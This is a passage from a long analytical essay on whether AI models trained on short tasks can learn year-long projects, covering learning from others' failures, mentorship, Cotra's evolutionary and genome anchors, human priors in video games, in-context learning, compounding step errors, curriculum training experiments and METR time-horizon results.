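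The mistake comes from how the method counts successes and failures. Between one failure and the next, the number of earlier failures stays the same while the number of successes rises. Each new failure therefore comes when the number of successes is at its highest since the last failure, which makes successes seem to cause failure. But failures are no more common late in the series than early on, so the analysis can fit both patterns only if accumulated failures appear to prevent new ones. Bennett and Snyder also found that the significance tests were unreliable, giving significant results at the 5% level nearly half the time in data without any learning.

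When they applied a better method to liver transplants, they found no direct evidence that surgical teams learned from failure. They did not reanalyse the launches, and they say that additional variables in a study may weaken or remove the problem. The result that matters most here is the one about other organisations' failures. The counting mistake should affect it less, because another company's failure does not end a run of one's own successes. But the number of other organisations' failures can only go up, and rockets improved for many reasons over those 46 years, so the launch study is weaker support for vicarious learning than its size suggests.

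### Whether good mentors teach or choose well

Successful scientists often had successful mentors, but this could be true even if the mentors taught them nothing. Suppose 60% of strong students and 20% of weak ones succeed, whoever supervises them. If four out of five students in famous laboratories are strong, compared with one in five elsewhere, then 52% of students in famous laboratories will succeed, compared with 28% elsewhere. This resembles the selection among experts that made experience look useful, but here it happens when students join a laboratory.

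A 2018 study of almost 19,000 researchers found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more to later success than doctoral mentors. *Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level*, which cites the study, reports that the benefit came mainly from combining the two mentors' ideas. But postdoctoral mentors have more evidence when choosing whom to take on, because the candidates have already finished a doctorate, so the difference may partly reflect better selection.

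Mentorship is difficult to measure. In *Mentorship is not co-authorship*, Garmire (2021) criticises a paper that counted co-writing articles with senior colleagues as informal mentorship. For her, a mentor is someone committed to passing on what they have learned, and a list of authors does not show that commitment.

Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi came closer to separating teaching from selection in a 2020 study of scientists and their former students. They compared mentors with similar records and similar students, and some of these mentors later won major scientific prizes. The students had trained before the prize, so they could not have chosen their mentor because of it. Students of the future winners were considerably more likely to win prizes themselves, and they did best when they worked on their own topics, which suggests they learned something more general than the mentor's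 subject.

Selection may still explain part of the difference, since an ambitious student might recognise an exceptional scientist before a prize committee does. A mentor who wins a prize can also help former students by nominating them for others. Even if teaching explains the whole difference, it is unclear what the mentors taught. They might have passed on judgement gained from finished projects, or just been better at teaching writing and experimental design. Comparing equally able mentors who had completed very different numbers of projects could help settle this.

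### What the record leaves out

*Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* explains how people can learn the wrong lesson even from careful study of other people's outcomes. Failed companies disappear, and books and the business press concentrate on successful ones. Suppose 30% of bold companies survive and earn $10 million a year, while 90% of cautious ones survive and earn $4 million. Anyone who looks only at survivors will conclude that bold companies earn two and a half times as much as cautious ones. If the failures count as zero, the bold companies average $3 million and the cautious ones $3.6 million.

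Scientific journals have a similar bias, which is why the apparent benefits of brain training shrank when Gobet and Sala corrected for unpublished results. Inside organisations, people have reasons to hide failures. Bennett and Snyder quote the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of their organisations' failures were truly blameworthy. The executives usually said between 2% and 5%, but admitted that they treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) points out that failed rocket launches are hard to conceal. This makes rocket launches an unusually good case for learning from others.

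Tacit knowledge also never reaches the record, because the people who have it can't put it into words. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser in the early 1970s and found that none succeeded from written sources alone. The laboratories needed contact with someone who had already built one. A student can watch her mentor work and pick up some of the tacit knowledge that is missing from the published paper.

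A good record also helps only if people see that it applies to their own project. The Space Review describes how an Atlas rocket, and then a Thor, caught up with the payload it had just released. About forty years later, on SpaceX's third Falcon 1 launch, leftover thrust from the engine pushed the first stage into the second just after they separated. The Falcon had a new kind of engine, so its designers may not have seen the old failures as precedents.

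Some projects have no precedent. In *Launch failures*, Eleazer writes that people could have foreseen some failures from data they already had, but that in one failure, flawed solid motors, unusual cold and strong winds combined in a way that no earlier data had shown to be catastrophic. Past records can give a rough idea of how common such surprises are. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes Alan Turing's estimate, which is the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. If 40 out of 400 recorded failures had a cause that appeared only once, the chance that the next failure will have a new cause is about 10%.

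An engineer cannot predict from that number what the new cause will be. When surprises are rare, the number can also be wrong by a large fraction of the true value. Mossel and Ohannessian (2019), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that no method can reliably estimate the probability of unseen outcomes to within a given percentage of its true value without assuming something about how the outcomes are distributed.

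### What a model can learn from the record

Some of the text that language models learn from describes the outcomes of long projects. After processing the methods section of a three-year trial, a model may have to predict whether the patients got better, and the next word provides the answer. If someone wrote a thousand words about each of the 4,663 launches, the model could learn from 46 years of outcomes in under five million words, which a person could read in about eight working weeks.

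If people learn to do long projects mainly from other people's outcomes, premise 4 is false, but the counting argument's conclusion could still be true. The effective horizon length would be short because earlier generations had already waited for those outcomes. How well text-trained models can use this knowledge to succeed at their own projects is a separate, experimental question.

The record is still small next to the 300 trillion year-long attempts that Cotra's long-horizon estimate allows for. Even a billion well-documented projects would amount to only one for every 300,000 of those attempts. Recorded outcomes could replace the attempts only if a model, like a student, learned most of what it needed in other ways, or learned far more from each account than whether the project succeeded.

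A model will also learn any bias in the record. If it reads mostly about surviving companies, it will learn to expect bold plans to succeed. Developers could correct some of this by buying private records, such as a drug company's files on abandoned compounds. They could also pay experienced people to grade a model's plans, as a mentor does for a student. Grading would take minutes, although the grader might have needed thirty years to learn how to do it. If nobody has finished a particular kind of project, no such records or graders exist, so someone has to run one and wait for the outcome.

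## Evolution and human learning efficiency as a rival explanation

A researcher can learn from short tasks, from her own projects and from other people's records, but she also starts with a brain that natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of generations. She may need only a few long projects because evolution gave her an unusual ability to learn from few examples. A model did not evolve, so developers would have to give it this ability some other way. Cotra considers this the most likely reason the effective horizon length would be long.

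### Cotra's case, step by step

She argues that to transform the economy, a single model would have to replace workers in a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of scientific research. A replacement worker has to pick up new skills on the job, and an automated scientist has to master ideas that were not in its training data. She concludes that either one must learn about as efficiently as a person.

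Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error. It is much less efficient than human learning. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, whereas the program AlphaStar needed 400,000 subjective years of play. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, processed 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Cotra estimates that this equals about 3,000 years of reading, yet GPT-3 was much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language.

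Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without making it dramatically more efficient, so Cotra doubted that they could hand-design a learner as efficient as a person. They would instead need meta-learning, which uses gradient descent to find a model with its own, better way of learning.

Evolution seems to have improved animals' ability to learn, as well as their skill at particular tasks. Cotra infers this from examples such as dogs, which can learn over several months to guide blind people or find drugs, tasks their wild ancestors never had to do. Generations probably lasted several months or years on average, so she uses that as the "naive" default horizon for meta-learning, though she says the true figure could be much lower.

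By 2022, Cotra had largely given up the first step. She thought models could transform the world by speeding up AI research, and that they could do this after inefficient training on short coding tasks, with efficient learning coming later. If she was right, the effective horizon length for the first transformative systems could be short regardless of what evolution did, and even if the counting argument is wrong about people.

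### How long it takes to compare two learners

The last step is also open to question. Natural selection gets one result per lifetime, but finding out which of two learners is better doesn't take a lifetime. Suppose one model masters an unfamiliar game within an hour 60% of the time and another does so 50% of the time. By the standard of the pilot-study example, a developer could detect the difference from about 390 attempts by each model, none longer than an hour. Cotra's video-game example uses a one-hour horizon for the same reason.

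The natural horizon for meta-learning is therefore the time it takes to learn the skill, which may be far shorter than a generation. For running year-long projects, that could still be years. It would be shorter if a model that had learned to pick up games quickly could also pick up long projects quickly, but this again depends on transfer, in this case of the ability to learn.

Evolution can't have selected people for running laboratories or large companies. If these have existed for about 200 years, that is only eight generations, and hardly anyone's ancestors ran one. Whatever people inherited must be more general. Cotra suggests that people who were slightly more intelligent than their neighbours could win more allies and defeat more enemies, so competition kept favouring intelligence. Holding an alliance together for ten years is also a long project, and some of the skills may carry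 over to running a company. It is harder to think of an ancestral task that would have prepared anyone to choose a research question.

If evolution selected for managing long social undertakings, a machine might need long episodes to acquire the same ability, but short exercises might be enough if evolution instead selected for learning quickly from whatever happens. Both abilities would have helped people survive and have children, so we can't infer from the length of a generation which one evolution favoured.

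### What the genome can hold

The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information. Cotra's median transformative model has 400,000 times as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Whatever evolution contributed to people's ability to carry out long projects has to fit in the genome, along with the instructions for the rest of the body.

She bases her genome anchor on this limit. She keeps a long horizon, from one to 32 years, but assumes that developers need only enough episodes to set about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. Her median estimate then comes to about two billion five-year episodes, compared with 300 trillion one-year episodes in her long-horizon estimate.

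Cotra interprets the genome anchor in two ways. The first is that researchers might design a model as compact as the genome. She is quite sceptical of this, because each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations per step, instead of the usual one to a hundred, and because designing such a model would probably require a much better understanding of how genes build a brain. The second is that developers might train an ordinary large model mostly over short horizons, and the genome's size would limit how many long episodes they had to add.

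She finds the second interpretation more plausible but still doubts it. If it were right, training a model to learn new video games the way people do should have cost only a few million dollars in 2020, but nobody had managed it.

The genome's size only sets an upper limit on the information it carries. Cotra notes that mouse genomes are essentially the same size as human genomes, so size alone can't explain the difference in ability between mice and people. But a small amount of information can be very valuable. The temporal-difference rule fits on one line, yet a learner can use it to acquire values for thousands of situations. Evolution could have taken an enormous number of lifetimes to find a rule that takes up very little space in the genome.

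### Whether childhood does the training

A person's ability to learn quickly may also come from childhood. In an online discussion of *two year update on my personal ai timelines*, one participant compared a newborn's brain to a trained network, with evolution as the training. Another replied that the genome is tiny compared with the information stored in the brain's connections, so nearly all of that information must come from experience. The second participant estimated that people take in about a million bits a second, or 10¹⁵ bits in their first 32 years.

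A third participant asked why anyone would call people efficient learners, given how much data they take in. At a guess of 20 bits per token, GPT-3's training text contained about 6 × 10¹² bits, less than a hundredth of what people receive through their senses. Another participant answered that most of what people see and hear is repetitive and teaches them little, and that they learn abstract subjects from only about 10¹⁰ bits of language. The same participant cited Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in infancy and became a writer, as a sign that there are limits to how much abstract learning depends on sights and sounds.

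These are rough estimates that depend heavily on what counts as useful information. But if a researcher learns quickly because of what she did as a child, her ability came from a huge number of short experiences, such as stacking blocks and asking questions. This would support premise 4, that people acquire the skill for long projects on short tasks. Her sample efficiency would result from transfer, so the two explanations would no longer be rivals.

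### What players bring to a new game

Experiments with video games show how much prior knowledge helps people learn. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and takes a key to a door. They then changed its appearance to hide familiar cues but kept the layout and the shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

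| Change to the game | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects look like plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as enemies that look like coins | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
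| Objects look like plain blocks and are hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these cues hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

In the original version of the game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. With all the cues hidden, players wandered almost at random, and so many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls, even they found the game extremely hard, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

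Familiar cues explain only part of the difference between people and machines. In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 actions with the original graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. A program that learned by trial and error, with an added reward for curiosity, needed about four million with either set of graphics. Hiding all the cues in the larger game made people take eleven times as long. If hiding them had the same effect in the smaller game, people would still need less than a hundredth as many actions as the program. But they would still know that things fall and that games have goals, so a better way of learning may not explain all of their remaining advantage.

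The experiment can't show where the players' knowledge came from. They must have learned what keys are for during their lives, but infants already have a basic notion of objects at two months. Dubey and colleagues point out that the knowledge infants acquire earliest is also the knowledge players do worst without. Evolution may have supplied this most important part, or babies may learn the most useful things first.

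*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) compares people with a program on four Atari games, chosen so that people eventually do better at two and the program at the other two. In three of the games, people reached the level of a professional tester within 15 minutes. In all four, they needed only a few minutes to beat the score the program reached after 115 hours of play. Tsividis and colleagues call this comparison unfair because the program also had to learn to see.

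They then tested what helps people play Frostbite, a game about crossing ice floes and building an igloo. Blurring the birds and fish did not significantly change players' first scores, which averaged 417 points with the blur and 356 without. Reading the manual raised the average to 1,848, and watching someone else play for 90 seconds raised it to 1,144. The researchers suggest that people quickly form a theory of how a game works and use it to plan. Knowing about real birds doesn't help much, because the game's birds push the player around.

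*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to machines. If designers can build this way of learning into machines by hand, the machines won't need evolution's long training to acquire it, though Cotra doubts that hand-designed methods will go far enough.

Both sets of experiments support the idea that people learn efficiently, but the games took minutes and gave players rapid feedback. Being able to work out what a key does may not help much in judging a five-year research programme.

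### Learning from the prompt

Language models can also learn from a few examples. If you show a model three invented words and their plurals, it can often work out the rule and form the plural of a fourth. In this process, called in-context learning, a model uses examples or feedback in its prompt (the text it receives) to improve at a task while its parameters stay the same.

Training to predict the next token can produce this ability because each document has its own patterns. A character in a novel might have an unusual way of speaking, and a model that learns this from her early lines will predict her later ones more accurately. The training scores every prediction at once, so it rewards learning within a document without needing episodes that last a generation. In-context learning is therefore a form of meta-learning with a short horizon.

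In 2020, Cotra did not think GPT-3's in-context learning refuted her argument. The tasks it could do were ones a person would understand from the description and finish in under a minute, without learning anything new. She was looking for a model that could do something like master an unfamiliar video game, and knew of no strong example.

Developers now have tests of almost exactly that. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of grid games whose rules and goals players must discover for themselves. According to *Schema* (2026), which describes an AI agent that learns such games by writing programs, later levels combine earlier rules into harder puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) expressed the hope that the test would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn.

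The score for each completed level is the square of the ratio of a good first-time human player's action count to the model's. If the person needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the model gets 1%.

*DiG-bench* (2026) reports a comparison of people and AI on text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games. People had been more efficient than AI systems at the original games. In the text versions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 29 steps per level and people needed 47, though the medians were almost the same, at 24 for Gemini and 23 for people. The text versions may have disadvantaged people by removing the kind of visual cues that helped Dubey's players, and these versions could not reproduce the games' logic exactly.

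If this result holds for more than five games, it weakens Cotra's case for a generation-long horizon, at least for skills that people learn in minutes or hours. Gemini worked out these games in about as few steps as people did, though no developer can have trained a model on trillions of year-long episodes. But the step count doesn't include the model's computation between moves or its practice on other games during training, and it has probably practised on far more games than people have.

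### Learning on the job

Patel, the podcast host who interviewed Shulman, argues that models still lack the kind of learning that makes people valuable at work. In an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to get models to edit transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, and unlike his human editors, they did not improve with practice. When he rewrote a bad paragraph, a model could give good suggestions for the next one, but by the end of the session it had lost what it learned.

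Patel compares this with teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He thinks nobody could learn to play that way, however good the notes were. Some systems summarise a session so they can continue it, but he found that one, Claude Code, would undo an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

This would be a serious problem in a long project. At four words a second, a year of full-time reading comes to nearly 29 million words. A researcher forgets most of what she reads, but she may remember in October why she rejected a method in February. A model that relies on summaries has to predict which details will matter months later when it writes each summary.

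Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a biologist who has to decide whether dots on a slide are macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that nobody wants to set up new training for every small part of a job. He also thinks developers would not pay for so much practice with browsers and spreadsheets if they expected models to learn on the job soon. This second argument is weaker evidence because, as Patel partly accepts, teaching a common skill once may be cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately.

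Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggests in a reply to the earlier essay that people learn on the job mainly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting. He thinks developers could train models in a similar way. Models learn less from each experience and are worse at judging their own work, but he considers these differences of degree, and both are shrinking. Greenblatt also expects AI systems to automate AI research before they can learn on the job as efficiently as the best people, which would again make Cotra's first step unnecessary.

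In June 2025, Patel thought there was a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, gave the same odds for the end of 2028, because he expects AI systems to speed up the research needed. By December, Patel expected this ability to take another five to ten years, with gradual improvements along the way.

Patel based his complaints on the models of 2025, so some details may be out of date. The game results show that models can learn within a session, which he already accepted. But they do not show that models can build on what they learn over months of work, which is his main doubt.

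### Evidence that could separate the explanations

We can't tell from the number of projects in a career whether a researcher learned mainly from short tasks or inherited an ability to learn a lot from each long project. She could finish the same forty projects and become equally competent either way.

The experiment proposed earlier, in which two groups get the same hours of practice but only one does any long projects, would help distinguish these explanations. If practice on short tasks carries over, both groups should make equally good decisions in the first weeks of a year-long project. If people need long examples but learn quickly from them, the group that practiced only on short tasks should start well behind and nearly catch up after one or two projects.

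Neither result would show whether people inherit their ability to learn quickly. Researchers could investigate that by hiding familiar cues in a longer task, as Dubey and colleagues did in a short one. For example, they might ask people to run a simulated business for several weeks in which prices, customers and suppliers follow unfamiliar rules. If people took ten times as long to learn this as to learn a familiar business, their usual speed would depend heavily on knowledge picked up during their lives. If they hardly slowed down, they would probably have a general ability to learn quickly, though it might still come from childhood.

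A similar experiment with AI models would be easier to interpret, because developers can control everything a model has practised. They could train a model only on episodes of less than an hour, then count how many week-long projects it needed to become good at them. If it needed only a few, training on short episodes would have been enough to produce an efficient learner. The result would be less clear if the model had been trained on human text, because it might have copied ways of learning that people developed through evolution or long experience.

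## Whether AI models trained on short tasks can do long ones

Premise 5 of the counting argument is that machines can learn long-horizon work from short tasks. To test this, a team trains a model on episodes up to a certain length, where an episode is one attempt at a task followed by feedback. The team then compares the model's scores on much longer tasks before and after training. Good results at ten or a hundred times the training length would support the premise.

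The team has to measure task length carefully, because a long run is not always a long task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. Runs of one test, Vending-Bench, exceed 20 million tokens even though the decisions are simple. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) therefore measures a task's length by the fewest useful actions that would complete it. By this measure, a task that takes one small step is short even if an agent (a model that acts on its own, usually with software tools) spends 50 actions failing at it.

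The timing of feedback also matters. A developer can join ten short problems into one long one and reward the model only for the final answer. Each problem is short, but the training episode is ten problems long, so success at that length would not support premise 5.

### How small errors add up

Training on short tasks could help with long ones just by making each step more reliable. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing t steps is p^t, and the longest task it can complete with probability s is:

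t = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Chance of getting each step right | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% makes it capable of tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks tiny on a single step.

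If a year-long project consisted of 2,000 one-hour steps, a model would need to get 99.965% of them right to have an even chance of finishing. That allows about one mistake in 2,900 steps. A model that caught and repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes could make one mistake in 290 steps and have the same chance.

The formula assumes that a model is as reliable at the hundredth step as at the first. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, they gave the model a word, and it had to add that word's number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct by the fifteenth.

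The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier answers that a model could see. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone caused part of the drop. The more wrong answers the researchers planted, the lower accuracy fell, and this happened in larger models too. The researchers suggest that next-token prediction teaches models to continue a text the way it began, including its mistakes.

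Models that reason before answering did not. In a separate test of how many steps a model could complete in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed within four steps when it had to answer directly, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, completed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. None of these models is newer than 2025. The task also supplied the whole plan, so q, the chance that the plan is sound in the earlier model of a project, was 100%, and the results show only how reliably a model carries out instructions.

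### Practice on short problems, tests on longer ones

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) came close to running the experiment that premise 5 calls for. They joined school maths problems into chains, so that the answer to one problem became a number in the next. They trained one copy of Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, only on single problems. They trained another copy, with the same amount of compute, on single problems and then on longer and longer chains, up to five problems, rewarding it only for the right final answer.

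| Problems in the chain | Before training | After practice on single problems | After working up from one to five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 37.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 21.4% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

Practice on single problems raised the score on single problems by four percentage points but barely changed the score on longer chains. This counts against the simplest version of premise 5. The formula can also overestimate success on chains. It predicts that a model that solves 82.8% of single problems will solve about 69% of pairs, but this one solved 35%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long chains require separate skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Some of the shortfall may instead arise because putting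 one answer into another problem can produce awkward numbers that make the second problem harder.

The copy that worked up to chains of five problems did slightly better on chains of six to eight, which it had never practised, but still failed at least 96% of them. Skills carried over better to the next length up. After practising chains of up to three, the model solved 15.6% of chains of four, compared with 6.7% before training. Similarly, a student who moves from a day's essay to a week's assignment can reuse most of what she knows.

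The order of practice also mattered. Copies that trained only on chains of five, or on all five lengths mixed, did worse on chains of five than the untrained model.

Practice on chains also helped with some unrelated tasks. The score on a logic test rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while ordinary training on single problems lowered it to 12.4%. The score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5% with chains and to 6.9% with ordinary training. The score on a geometry test fell slightly. So a model can learn something general about multi-step work from easy material, but in this experiment it had to practise multi-step work.

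In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) separately tested how a model handles unfamiliar problems and how it handles longer ones. They trained a small network on paths of up to 20 steps to find the shortest path between two points on a grid map. On new maps, it succeeded more than 90% of the time at the lengths it was trained on. On longer paths, its success rate fell to 77% for 21 to 30 steps and 53% for 31 to 40.

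To test whether the network failed on longer paths only because they contained more hard parts, the researchers cut each path into two pieces short enough to be familiar. For paths of 31 to 40 steps, the network solved both pieces 80% of the time. When it could solve both, it got the whole path right only 59% of the time. More attempts at each answer did not solve the problem. The network needed some slightly longer examples in training to do better.

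Shortest paths should be a favourable case for training on short tasks, because every section of a shortest path is itself a shortest path. A traveller heading for a distant town can therefore aim for a nearer one on the way. A researcher can't easily do the same, because she often doesn't know which nearer goals lie on the way to a discovery. But the network was tiny and had to write out its route without reasoning first, a restriction that also made the models in Sinha's test perform worse.

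Clutter from earlier steps can also cause failures. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-1.7B trained on four-action tasks in which each action builds on earlier results. On sixteen-action tasks, when all earlier actions were correct, the model chose correctly 79 times out of 80 in the first four actions and 42 times out of 80 in the last four. When the researchers showed it the contents of at most two recent results, it chose correctly 70 times out of 80 in the last four.

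Even with the shorter view, the model completed only 4 of 20 sixteen-action tasks, compared with 19 of 20 four-action tasks. Multiplying its accuracies at each stage gives an expected 5 or so completions out of 20, so the accumulation of errors across stages explains nearly all of the failures that remained with the shorter view.

### Shortening the task for the model

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) provide more encouraging evidence for premise 5 in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. They built tasks that had the same rules and needed the same kind of reasoning but differed in the number of actions. Greater length alone made training severely unstable. Models trained with shorter horizons learned more steadily and also did better on longer versions of the tasks.

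*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports two ways of shortening the horizon that worked. One let the model use larger actions that bundled several steps together, and the other divided the overall goal into subgoals. The tasks were Sudoku, web navigation and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. In each, someone designing the training can identify sensible bundles or subgoals. In a research programme, finding good subgoals is a large part of what the researcher has to learn, so a developer who supplied them would be doing some of the work for the model.

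*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest extension beyond training length. A language model usually reasons in one continuous text. It tends to repeat itself when that text runs far longer than in training, and it may also stop too early because training rewarded only answers that arrived within the limit. According to the paper, earlier training methods helped models use about three to four times the training length before performance levelled off.

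In one method, the model reasons for a stretch, writes a summary of one or two paragraphs, discards the reasoning and continues from the summary. Each stretch stays about as long as the ones it practised, however long the whole effort becomes. In training, the model often starts from a stored summary of an earlier attempt, so it can practise the middle of a long effort without producing the beginning.

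Wu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model with a limit of 16,000 tokens per attempt. On problems from HMMT, a university-run maths tournament for school students, it scored 40% with that limit and nearly 70% with 512,000 tokens, 32 times as many. On a set of olympiad problems, its score rose from 41% to 58% with 16 times as many tokens. It also beat the original model on science questions, although it was trained only on maths. The original model improved with the same stop-and-summarise procedure, but by less, so training accounts for only part of the gain. *QED-Nano* (2026) applies the method to proving theorems and also keeps training episodes short.

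This is good evidence that short episodes can teach a model to use much more thinking time, but the problems did not get longer. A model that goes wrong on a maths problem can start again and lose only computation, and the developer can check its answer after any stretch of reasoning. Someone two months into a three-year clinical trial can't start again so easily or check the result yet. A developer who wanted to train a model from that point would have to wait for the trial to end or find another way to judge the work.

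### What happens with long training episodes

If practice on short tasks doesn't carry over far enough, developers could train models on long tasks directly. In Cotra's formula, the compute this takes grows in proportion to the length of each episode, but with current methods it can take much more than that.

Motwani and colleagues give a mathematical reason. When the only reward is for the final result, nearly all the useful information comes from attempts that succeed. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an untrained model gets each one right half the time. It will succeed about once in a million attempts. If it first learns to get each of the first 19 steps right 99% of the time, it will succeed in 41% of attempts, even though it still gets the last step right only half the time, and it can learn that step quickly. In their simplified mathematical model, the number of attempts needed for each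 useful update grows exponentially with the task's length if training starts with the full task, but only in proportion to length if the task is lengthened in stages. However, they assume that practice at one length never improves the skills specific to a longer one, so we can't use their result to estimate how much transfer to expect.

Luck during a long episode adds to the difficulty. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) explains that the same action can lead to very different results depending on what the agent does afterwards, and that this variance can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Many developers score an attempt by comparing its result with an average. This has worked well for maths problems answered in one turn, but it removes less of the noise when an agent takes many turns.

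A value function would let the model learn before the final result, as the researcher did after skipping a calibration, but its errors can accumulate. Temporal-difference learning estimates the value of each situation from the estimated value of the next, so errors in later estimates carry over to earlier ones. If each estimate added an error of 0.001 in the same direction, a situation 512 steps from the end would be off by about 0.5, enough to make a hopeless project seem to have a 50% chance of success. If the model instead based each estimate on the situation 64 steps later, it would need only eight estimates to cover the same distance, and the same error in each would add up to 0.008.

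*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this problem in simulated robots that learned from up to a billion recorded moves per task, 1,000 times the usual amount. All four standard methods failed completely on the hardest task, which involved moving eight cubes, although they could solve versions with fewer cubes. Networks up to 35 times as large did not master the eight-cube task either.

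They then tested the explanation on a simulated combination lock, in which one wrong choice sends the learner back to the start. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 positions, a learner that updated its values one step at a time got worse faster than one that looked 64 steps ahead. On the robot tasks, methods that shortened the horizon in this way also improved more with additional data.

Some developers train on long tasks anyway. *KLong* (2026) describes an open-source agent that first learned to imitate thousands of long runs by a stronger model, cut into overlapping pieces, and then trained by trial and error with a time limit that was extended in stages. Its training tasks came from published research papers, with a marking scheme for each. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes a wider move towards feedback on individual steps as tasks get longer. Both approaches avoid waiting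 for a single final result, but neither relies entirely on short tasks.

### What METR's results add

METR tests much larger models than these experiments do, on more practical work. It measures a finished model's time horizon, which doesn't show how developers trained the model. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for its GPT-5, released in August 2025. In May 2026, METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, about 270 times GPT-4's figure.

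The exact numbers are uncertain. A correction in March 2026 lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20%, so the GPT-5 figure may be somewhat too high. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and it did not regard the figures it published in June as robust. The tests therefore can't measure how much further the newest models have gone.

If developers had trained these models only on episodes lasting a few minutes, their success at 16-hour tasks would be strong evidence for premise 5. But the large laboratories rarely say how long their training episodes are. Most published episode lengths are for small models, such as the one trained on 16,000 tokens, and KLong deliberately used very long runs. If training episodes at the large laboratories grew along with the time horizon, METR's results would show that long training works, which is a different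 claim from premise 5.

The record gives the premise some support. All these models began with next-token prediction, which gives feedback at every token, and they could hardly do hours of programming without what they learned from it. We can't tell how much practice on long tasks they needed in addition.

Most of METR's tasks are also software tasks, whose results a program can often check. *The Horizon Gap* adds that a model's ability is hard to separate from the effect of its harness, the software that manages its work and helps it recover from errors. A better harness could let an agent complete longer tasks even if the model had learned nothing new.

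A 50% success rate is also much lower than most employers would accept. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, a 50% chance of completing a 16-hour task would imply an 80% chance of completing a task of about five hours, and a 99% chance of completing one of 14 minutes. Real agents may fail more at the start or recover later, so these figures are only a guide.

### From a day's clear task to a year's open question

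A year-long project of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long as a 16-hour task, or about seven doublings. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, seven doublings would take about 20 months. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives a slower rate for the period since 2019, one doubling every seven months, at which they would take about four years. A model would then still have only a 50% chance of completing a year-long project of the kind METR tests, in which someone has already decided what counts as success.

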